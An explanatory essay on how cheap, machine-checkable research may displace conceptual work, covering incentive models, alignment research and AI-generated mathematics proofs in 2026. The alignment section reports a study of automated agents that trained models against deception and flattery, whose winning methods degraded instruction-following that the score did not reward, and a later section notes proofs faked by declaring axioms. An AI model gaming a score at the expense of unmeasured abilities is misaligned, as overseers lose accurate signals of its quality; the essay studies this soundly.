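# Protecting hard-to-verify research when automatically checkable work is cheap

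## How checkable work displaces research that needs judgement

A program can confirm within seconds that a proof in a formal language is valid, or that new code passes its tests. Only people who know the subject can judge whether a new concept will prove fruitful, or whether a field has spent ten years on the wrong question, and they often remain unsure for years. AI systems have sharply cut the cost of work that a program can check. Judging the rest still takes experts' time, and both kinds of work compete for the same grants, journal pages, conference slots and jobs.

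Now that automatically checkable work is easy to produce, scientists, funders and editors have begun to ask whether it will push out research that needs judgement, and what could protect that research. Their proposals include reserved funding, expert-judged prizes, separate review tracks, new journal policies and limits on using AI as a grader. How much any of these is needed depends on how the displacement happens and whether it does harm.

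### What a program can check and what it cannot

Automatically checkable work is research whose success a program can decide, for example with a proof checker, a test suite or a benchmark score. Hard-to-verify research is research whose worth only informed people can judge, often years later. Much of it is conceptual, meaning that it defines problems, concepts or frameworks rather than answering existing questions. Some of it is strategic, meaning that it concerns which questions a field should pursue and in what order.

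In mathematics, a formal proof of a stated theorem can be checked, but the invention of a concept can't be checked in the same way. Évariste Galois used what mathematicians now call groups to study equations around 1830, and his work drew little notice until Joseph Liouville published it in 1846. In machine learning, a script can score a model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by comparing the last number the model writes with the right answer. Researchers can only argue about whether the score measures reasoning, and what "reasoning" should mean for a language model. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, a researcher can measure how often a chatbot complies with the harmful requests in a benchmark such as HarmBench. Nobody has a comparable score for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when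 no human can check the report.

A proof assistant is the clearest case of an automatic check. It is a program in which a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some whole number k. Given a = k + k and b = m + m, the user offers k + m as the number whose double is a + b, and Lean confirms by the rules of arithmetic that the two sides are equal. If the user had offered k + m + 1, Lean would have marked the line and displayed the equation that remained unproved. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step, so a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the author, human or machine. The kernel establishes soundness, which is whether the claims are correct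 and supported. A person must still make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and judge the theorem's significance, which is how much it matters to understanding or to later work.

Most science falls between proofs that software can check and work that only judgement can assess. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, order fields by how quickly and completely a researcher learns of an error. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies a result or returns a detailed error trace within seconds. In materials research, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a compound is stable. Trying to make the compound can take months and give a result that needs interpretation.

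Expert judgement also varies in quality. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes fuzzy tasks that people judge easily, even if they cannot say exactly why an answer is right, from those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It is therefore sometimes too optimistic to assume that experts can judge hard-to-verify research.

### Effort follows reward

Economists worked out how measurement distorts effort long before AI. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of them easy to measure and some hard. In the simplest version the employee spends t₁ hours on the measurable task and t₂ hours on the other, and chooses both to maximise

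$$p_1 t_1 + p_2 t_2 - C(t_1 + t_2)$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the pay that an extra hour brings on each task and C is the personal cost of the total hours. An extra hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The employee therefore puts every hour into the task that pays more, and divides the time only if p₁ = p₂. Economists call this the equal-compensation principle: returns must match at the margin, or the worse-paid task gets no attention.

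An employer could raise pay for the neglected task, but the rest of the model explains why that may be too expensive. Pay can depend only on some measure of the work. If the measure is noisy, pay varies with luck, and a risk-averse employee wants compensation for that. With independent noise on each task, this compensation comes to ½rp²σ² per task, where r is the employee's risk aversion, p the bonus rate and σ² the variance of the measure. As σ² grows, the bonus worth offering on the hard-to-measure task shrinks towards zero, and equal compensation then lowers the other bonus too. The best contract may be a flat salary with no bonus, even for a task the employer can measure perfectly, as long as the employee would do some work without one.

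Researchers are rewarded mostly with publications, citations and jobs. Suppose that a checkable result takes 100 hours and earns 10 units of credit, while a conceptual paper takes 200 hours and earns 20. Both earn 0.1 units per hour, so a researcher may happily do some of each. If AI then cuts the time for the checkable result to 20 hours, that result earns 0.5 units per hour, and the conceptual paper would have to earn 100 units to match it. This gives researchers a reason to switch to checkable work even if nobody thinks less of conceptual work than before.

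The example depends on a checkable result still earning 10 units when everyone can produce five times as many. If hiring committees cut that to 2, the hourly returns would be equal again. Committees that read papers might do this quickly, but those that count papers would not. Science also has no single employer who could switch everyone to a flat salary. A university that stopped rewarding output would still send its graduates into a job market that rewards it. But many researchers do conceptual work because they love it, and in the model this unpaid motivation is what makes a flat salary workable.

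AI also changes which questions seem worth asking. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models scientists who choose how far beyond existing knowledge to aim, with AI tools that are good at filling gaps within it. These scientists ignore weak AI but limit their ambition to match AI of moderate ability, so novelty does not move in only one direction as AI improves. This is a theoretical result from a working paper, and it concerns novelty, which only partly overlaps with difficulty of verification.

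Even without AI, a field can drift towards whatever passes review. In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell gives the example of survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to different question wordings and compare their answers. Reviewers in political science came to demand a convincing account of cause and effect, which is difficult and expensive to give about the real world but easy to give about a survey with a built-in treatment. Farrell thinks that few of the resulting papers add much to knowledge of politics, though they plausibly help researchers win tenure. This is one insider's opinion, which he himself calls tendentious, but the incentive he describes has the same structure as the hours and credit above, because the method spread by meeting a test that was only loosely connected to the importance of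 the research.

### Volume fills fixed places

Farrell's essay also reports a suggestion by Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford Business School, that the AI coding agent Claude Code would let a single academic write thousands of empirical papers a year. Hall then published a complete replication, carried out by Claude Code, of one of his earlier papers. A reader of the essay objected that Hall's instructions were longer than the paper, and that the study could be automated only because Hall could write out every step in advance. This is a fair limit on what the replication shows, but checkable work also tends to be work whose steps can be written out in advance.

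An increase in checkable work can displace conceptual work because venues have a fixed number of places. Suppose a conference has 100 places and divides them in proportion to the number of acceptable submissions of each kind. If it receives 200 acceptable checkable papers and 100 acceptable conceptual ones, conceptual work gets 100 × 100/300, or about 33 places. If AI raises the number of acceptable checkable papers to 1,000 the next year and the number of conceptual ones stays the same, conceptual work gets 100 × 100/1,100, or about 9 places. It loses nearly three quarters of its places even though the papers are as good as before and the reviewers aren't biased against them.

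Something close to the proportional rule follows whenever reviewers decide only whether a paper clears a bar and have no common scale for ranking different kinds of paper above it. With such a scale, a conceptual paper would lose its place only to a more important one. The harm therefore comes as much from the missing scale as from the volume of checkable papers. Hurried reviewers could add to it, since a paper is quicker to accept when a program has already confirmed its soundness. Authors will also change what they submit. If half of the conceptual authors sent in checkable papers instead, there would be 50 conceptual entries against 1,050 checkable ones, and conceptual work would fall to 4 or 5 places.

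The conference could keep 33 conceptual places without a special rule by expanding to about 367 places. Online journals can expand this way, but funders and hiring committees mostly cannot, and readers' attention does not grow with the number of pages. Reserving 33 places for conceptual work would also keep the number steady, but the conference would have to decide what counts as conceptual. Mathematics already faced this kind of volume in 2026, when AI-written proofs were released in large numbers.

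### Tools and training signals exist where a score exists

The volume of research grows unevenly because AI systems are better at some work than at other work, partly because of how engineers train them. Training needs a signal, a number that rates each attempt. A proof assistant supplies one at almost no cost. The AI system proposes many proofs, the proof assistant accepts a few, and training strengthens whatever in the system produced those. Benchmarks do the same for code and question answering. For a new concept, the only available signal is someone's opinion, which is slow and expensive to get and may be wrong.

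Bisht and colleagues argue that this dependence on numbers also affects which problems researchers choose. They cite the McNamara fallacy, named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by statistics. An institution that commits it measures what is easy to measure, disregards what it cannot quantify, assumes that what it has not measured is unimportant, and finally declares that it does not exist. Machine learning needs numerical objectives and plenty of data in a convenient format, so research that uses AI drifts towards problems that have both. Bisht and colleagues call this technology-push, in which researchers have a powerful tool and look for problems that suit it, as opposed to demand-pull, in which they ask what is needed and build accordingly.

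Their running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in batteries. AI tools can now generate candidate materials to meet almost any numerical target. One convenient target is ionic conductivity, which is how easily charged atoms move through the material. But a usable battery also depends on how the material behaves where it touches the electrodes, and on whether a factory can make it in volume. Researchers have to judge which of these three problems currently holds the field back before they run the tool. A team that optimises conductivity because the tool handles it well has made that judgement by default.

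This is a position paper, and most of its evidence for the fallacy comes from the statistical study described below. Its one original experiment concerns something slightly different. In it, 12 leading models from four providers gave similar answers when asked for scientific hypotheses, including on open-ended questions. Bisht and colleagues also exempt mathematics from their doubts about autonomous AI because its checkers are fast. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a compatible forecast based on the economics of laboratories. They expect the cost of generating ideas to approach zero while the cost of physical validation hardly changes, so computationally verifiable fields may advance faster than the rest. Both groups compare mathematics with laboratory science, but conceptual work is worse placed than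 either because it has no experiment that could eventually test it.

Bisht and colleagues rely on *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a study published in *Nature* in 2026. In it, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which of 41.3 million papers used AI methods. The papers dated from 1980 to 2025 and covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The model identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) and agreed well with expert labels, scoring 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed papers and false alarms.

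To measure breadth, they used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the sample's centre. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. Because the samples were the same size, the smaller number of AI papers doesn't explain the gap. They also found that papers citing the same original work cited one another 22% less often when that work was an AI paper.

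Compared with scientists who did not use AI, those who did published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. If AI caused even part of these differences, scientists have a large incentive to move, and the model of the divided employee predicts that they will.

Readers have overinterpreted the 4.63% figure, which compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. AI papers make up less than 1% of the literature, so they cannot have narrowed the whole by that much on their own. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect, since scientists in crowded, data-rich areas may be more likely to adopt AI. But Evans's group at the University of Chicago, which took part in the research, calls the mechanism straightforward in the university's *The Thrill of Surprise*.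 Most of the AI studied is also conventional machine learning, such as support vector machines, not the agents that now write proofs and code.

The study is also limited as evidence that checkable work displaces judgement, because it links AI use to the availability of data rather than to how easily results can be checked. It found almost no relationship between AI use and funding priority or a topic's earlier impact. Research with plenty of data can still be hard to check, since a question studied through a large collection of patient records may take years of clinical judgement to settle, while a formal proof can be checked without any data. The study also leaves out mathematics and computer science, where automatic checking is strongest. It supports the claim that the available tools shape what researchers study, in six sciences and over decades. Neither it nor any study of comparable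 size has measured whether conceptual work has lost ground to checkable work.

### AI alignment as a test case

Alignment researchers have argued about this for longer than most, because their field contains both benchmarks and problems that nobody knows how to score. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field was "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two hypothetical researchers. Alice, a newcomer, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, realizes how hard it is, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue in front of a judge, and gets toy results. He stays because he feels he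 is making progress and his funders can see it. When this happens across a field, most of the people who remain are like Bob. Wentworth adds that researchers who glimpse the hard part of a problem flinch, turn back to an easier one, and then find a reason for doing so.

Wentworth says he takes the streetlighting claim as given, so his essay offers a mechanism but no measurements. The mechanism can operate without AI, because it requires only that progress be easier to see on some problems than on others. AI widens that difference by giving Bob his results in an afternoon.

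Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, drew a related distinction in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Legible problems are ones that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, while illegible problems are obscure or sit in a common blind spot. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem is unsolved, but they may release it despite an illegible one. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, because solving them removes the visible obstacles to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Researchers and funders also tend to neglect illegible problems because they too have trouble recognizing them. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists several examples, including whether AI systems are philosophically competent enough to help with safety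 research.

The argument depends on leaders holding back. Several readers doubted that they would, and one pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok produced its "MechaHitler" outburst. Dai himself passes on an older objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that a legible problem can be a stepping stone to a less legible one. A problem can also be legible without being checkable. Any minister can understand the worry that an AI might lie, but nobody can fully test for it. Dai's distinction concerns who will pay for work on a problem, while checkability concerns what AI can do about it, and problems that are neither legible nor checkable fare worst.

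*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how easy automatically checkable alignment research has become. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five copies of an AI agent worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, then repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and failing any one of them made the total zero.

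The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with flattery the lowest and exploiting loopholes in a stated goal the highest. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve its results. An agent cost about $4 an hour in language model computing charges, compared with $150 for a researcher.

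The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Methods had to pass a check on general ability, but the check could miss a fall of about ten points, and the agents had no incentive to preserve abilities that the score did not reward. The ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points on five failures. None of these drops was statistically clear on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten.

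Even so, the ratio in hourly cost is nearly forty to one, so agents could still be cheaper if the comparison strongly favours them. The study did not examine how this cost difference affects the rest of the field. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, and that agents have no score to improve where no benchmark exists. They envisage people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. Building a good benchmark for a failure that nobody has yet described is conceptual work, so under this arrangement AI raises the value of judgement, provided that somebody is still paid to exercise it.

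### When the shift is no loss

Perhaps the displaced work was not worth continuing. Conceptual research has no automatic check, so bad work can survive for a long time, and a field may accumulate a good deal of it. If AI makes a proof or a safety fix forty times cheaper, a sensible funder should buy more of them, and some of the money ought to come from programmes that have little to show. Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might be the right ones under his own selection model. Alice may have been right to leave, since she was making no progress and went on to do something else. Christiano's stepping-stones argument supports the same view, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower focus can help replication and speed up practical solutions to core questions.

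Shares can also be misleading. If checkable output grows fivefold while conceptual work continues with the same people and money, the conceptual share falls sharply even though the amount of conceptual work hasn't fallen. Crowding out is a fall in one kind of research because another kind takes the money, attention or posts it would have had. This happens with the 100 places, because their number is fixed, but not on a preprint server, which accepts almost everything.

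The reply to the efficiency argument is that the market cannot reallocate effort well when funders cannot judge the value of one kind of work. A funder comparing forty safety fixes with one essay on what "safe" ought to mean can estimate the value of the fixes but can only guess at the value of the essay. At the time of the decision, unproductive conceptual work looks much the same as work whose value will appear in fifteen years, as Galois's did. The delay may do more harm in alignment than elsewhere, because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that an over-optimistic safety assessment can lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone catches the error.

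Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two cases. Counts of people, hours and money in conceptual work, field by field, would show whether it is shrinking or only being outnumbered. The quality of the work being lost matters more. To measure it, a venue could keep the conceptual papers it rejected after volume rose, mix them with those it accepted before, and have experts rate them all without knowing which is which. If the newly rejected papers are clearly weaker, the rise in volume is pushing out the weakest work. If they are just as good, it is pushing out papers at random, as the proportional rule would. Interviews with people who leave conceptual work could distinguish those who, like Alice, ran out of ideas from those who ran out of funding.

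A slower test would compare fields that acquired automatic checkers early with similar fields that acquired them late, and follow both for a decade. If the checkers did harm, the early fields would solve many problems at first and then run short of new ones worth solving, and later researchers would cite fewer new concepts from them. In alignment, a quicker indicator is the share of serious failures in released systems that no benchmark had covered beforehand. A rising share would mean that effort had gone to the failures that benchmarks already measured.

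## Mathematics in 2026: mass-produced proofs and the profession's response

Mathematics was always likely to be the first field where easily produced, checkable work piled up, because it has the fastest checkers. In 2026 AI companies and their staff announced full or partial results on at least four of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI also published several hundred smaller results in a single day. Mathematicians responded with two declarations, a boycott and an advisory group. Nobody has yet counted the grants or posts that moved from one kind of mathematics to another, so the available evidence is what the companies released, how much the automatic checks settled, and whether the responses changed anything.

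### A warning in June and a breakthrough in September

Mathematicians organised before most of the results arrived. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met in Leiden in September 2025 to discuss automation, and a smaller group spent the next eight months drafting a common position. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 2 June. More than 150 professors backed it at the start, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), and it later gathered more than 4,400 signatures. The International Mathematical Union, the worldwide federation of national mathematical societies, endorsed it.

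The group warned that as technology companies become more involved in research, mathematicians may choose questions because automated tools can handle them, even when experts would judge others more significant, which is almost exactly crowding out. It also expected hiring, funding and recognition to start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, at the expense of people who lack the tools or refuse to use them.

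In June, mass-produced proofs were still mostly a forecast. OpenAI had announced a counterexample in May to Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, and it released ten more results on 1 August. On 28 August it began training a new internal model. On 8 September it announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations describing a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in finite time. The agents took about 88 hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI formează un grup consultativ pentru matematică*, and OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean. The company said it would not claim the prize for solving the problem.

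Reports differ on which version of the problem OpenAI solved. Mediafax repeats the company's statement that no outside force acts on the fluid in its proof, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a version with such a force. The Clay Institute's official description accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force, so the difference affects the strength of the result more than whether it answers the question. A dispute over credit began the same day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, accused OpenAI of building on their work without acknowledgement. OpenAI denies this.

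Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which one of them, Terence Tao, posted on his blog. They argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by racing to solve problems as a benchmark. The medallists wrote the text within a week because they thought the matter too urgent for the months of wide consultation that the Leiden group had undertaken.

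### Hundreds of manuscripts in a day

On 21 September OpenAI said its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. It published the results on 6 October as 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related findings. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and released the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, each result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium product.

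One manuscript contained a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is for computers to find approximate answers. Another contained claimed partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

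OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. The Indian Express reported that a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction, and that the other two depended on it. Of the 719 main results that remained, OpenAI's repository listed 300, or about 42%, as formalised in Lean. For the other 419, a mathematician had to read the manuscript to check the result.

The volume of results does harm because experts have to read them. If a specialist needed one month to work through each family of results, the 372 families released in one day would take 31 years of expert time. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, objected to companies handing this unpaid work to researchers when the texts might not be written with human readers in mind. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, said that the model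 had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt. These are individual impressions, but they fit the way mathematicians train. A doctoral student often spends years on one open problem, and can no longer use it for a thesis once a machine has solved it.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It said it had proved, in any number of dimensions, the Kakeya conjecture about sets in which a needle can point in every direction. It also said it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, and OpenAI did not release the proof.

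### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper, and said that he still had to master parts of the argument.

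The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, took one day to check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. They certified both the statement and the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

News reports differ on how much Alpöge proved. In his note, he also claims the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. The communities certified only the original hypothesis, so the wider claim rests on separate checks. In one, recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran all five main theorems, which cover both hypotheses, through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel, and found no errors. Several outlets reported that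 a written proof would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge has since apologised for joking about that figure, and nobody knows how long a good written version would be.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. A readable account was taking longer. Rubinstein's working guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. In December the Clay Institute had not decided whether Alpöge's proof qualified for its prize.

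### What a formal check leaves open

Certifying the Riemann proof took considerable work beyond the kernel's own check. Experts first had to confirm that the formal statement meant what Riemann meant, which was easy because Mathlib already contained a version that specialists had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. To make sure Alpöge had not proved a subtly different theorem, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with the theorem Alpöge had proved. Finally, they ran an exported copy of the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, so that neither a bug in one checker nor malicious code in the original files could produce a false pass.

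Each of these precautions guards against a real loophole. A user can declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and then "prove" it in one line that the kernel will accept. Rubinstein therefore listed the axioms behind the five theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. Definitions can also give a familiar-looking formula an unexpected meaning. In Mathlib, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. A famous old problem has a carefully vetted formal statement, but a theorem about newly invented objects may need someone to write and judge the definitions first.

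A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the accompanying Lean code and found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably correct, but the proof in the paper is unreliable. A mathematician who spends months on the paper is studying an argument that no program has checked, while the checked argument exists only as code. The same doubt applies to the 300 formalised results of 6 October until a person, or at least a tool that people trust to read both, compares each manuscript with its code. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told a meeting at the Royal Society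 on 29 October that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

Even if the paper and code matched perfectly, mathematicians would still complain that the code doesn't explain the result. Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark that McBurnett (2026) repeats in *After the heroes*. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that Alpöge's note read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and understand, so Alpöge's code does not count as one. Number theorists can now use the hypothesis in their own work whether or not they call the code a proof. But nobody can yet take a method from it and apply it to another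 problem, and mathematicians have usually valued such methods more than just knowing that a theorem is true.

### Proofs that only machines can check

There is also a good case for formal proof, and it predates the AI boom. In the 1990s Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, with hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculation. After years of review, the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, so Hales turned to formal proof, which took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude formalised an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

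Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that only a machine can check a proof of 17 million lines. It also answers the suspicion that one computer is simply approving another's work. Claude makes plausible guesses based on statistics, while Lean's kernel follows fixed rules exactly. Programmers have written several independent versions of the kernel, so a mistake would have to get past all of them.

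Human proofs without such a check can fare worse. Shinichi Mochizuki published a purported proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, and the wider mathematical community has never been able to absorb it. The Riemann proof is just as hard to read, but mathematicians stopped arguing about its correctness within days. If programs can check soundness, referees could in principle spend their time judging significance, which is what hard-to-verify research most needs from them. This is possible only if authors show that the code and the paper contain the same argument.

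### What a solved problem is for

Tao argued against mass-produced solutions in *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding landscape but are not the destination. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final answer. If a machine reaches the answer first, people may stop trying other approaches and miss the ideas they would have found along the way. He concluded that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was now harming mathematics.

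According to the medallists' declaration, nobody worried about this before because solving a famous problem used to require new insight. Fermat's Last Theorem has almost no uses, but to prove it Andrew Wiles established a deep connection between two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms, that number theorists have relied on ever since. Mathematicians could therefore reward solutions and trust that understanding would follow. AI systems weaken that link by making it easier to produce a solution without new understanding.

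Tao proposes changing what earns prestige. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians last summer, which McBurnett quotes, he asked his colleagues to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which means explaining and refereeing a result and finding the right proof to replace the first one. Shortly before the Leiden Declaration appeared, OpenAI published a video in which Tao praised its products' potential for research. Michael Harris of Columbia, one of the declaration's writers, criticised companies for repeatedly turning to Tao as the voice of mathematics.

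In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician who has worked on sphere packing for decades, examined the problems that undigested results cause. In programming, technical debt is the cleanup that code will need later even though it works now. Cohn starts from the claim that understanding and usefulness cannot be separated. People who lack understanding do not know which question would help them, so they can't just order answers from an expert. People also can't gain understanding by reading. They have to rework a discovery for themselves, with the discoverer's help, before it becomes common knowledge.

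Cohn then describes an unwritten bargain. Mathematicians publish lists of open problems to suggest where others might explore. In return for this guidance, whoever solves one explains the solution and, if possible, poses new problems. Cohn had spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, which helped her win the Fields Medal. He thinks everyone gained, including him, because her solution opened up new work. AI systems, by contrast, often produce correct but cryptic arguments full of needless calculation, which he calls "math slop". Untangling them is slow and unpleasant, and the profession gives little credit for it, though he expects that to change.

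PJ Media's opinion column *Rage Against the Machine* (2026) gave the bluntest reply. It argues that most American mathematicians live on public money, and that taxpayers pay for knowledge and breakthroughs, whoever or whatever produces them. The column is partisan, but mathematicians need to answer its argument because they have long justified their funding by the practical benefits of their work. Cohn would answer that those benefits come from understanding. *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician's article in Nautilus, gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. It depended on someone asking whether most of the measurements were necessary. The writer doubts that today's AI would have asked that question, although nobody has tested this.

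Mathematicians have also found some of the new results useful. According to Mosregtoday's *Математики рассказали о «странном положении» из-за решений ИИ*, the number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, had simplified his work and removed technical obstacles. He also said that nobody had verified the proof and that perhaps nobody understood it. His experience counts against Cohn's view that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", at least for a specialist who already knows how to use the answer. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, but she worries about the companies' growing influence over universities.

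The shortened Riemann proof suggests another reply to Cohn, which is that machines may clear the debt themselves. AI systems explain badly at present, but they cut the proof's code to a two-hundredth of its length in five days, and they may also learn to explain well. That would weaken the complaint about slop but have almost no effect on Tao's argument, which concerns the ideas people find while they search.

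### What the responses can enforce

The Leiden group recommended that authors disclose the AI tools they used, take sole responsibility for correctness, credit earlier work and refuse to list a machine as an author. It said that societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication and may require a human description of the central argument of any automated proof. It also said that funders should support public laboratories independent of industry and consider the declaration's values when they finance joint projects with companies.

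Most of these remedies protect correctness and credit, and few address the group's own warning about problem choice. Public laboratories would help if their staff chose questions differently from companies. The funding recommendation covers only collaborations with industry. The group did not propose that anyone set aside money or posts for work that automation cannot handle.

The declaration is not binding, and practice since June has been mixed. OpenAI signs its mathematical papers with the company's name and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names people, according to Quanta Magazine. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, but Johannes Schmitt, one of the declaration's writers, says that some authors conceal it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, rejects part of the principle. He thinks nobody should credit a human with the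 May counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, even though the model drew on difficult human mathematics. The main results of the autumn also bypassed peer review, since OpenAI announced its results on its website and Alpöge posted his on a personal page. Journals could enforce several of the recommendations through their submission rules. Hexagon, a new preprint server, already requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand.

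The medallists made no specific demands, yet their statement had the quickest effect. OpenAI responded by approaching several prominent mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent body instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had accepted no limits on their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The group says it has no power over any company's decisions.

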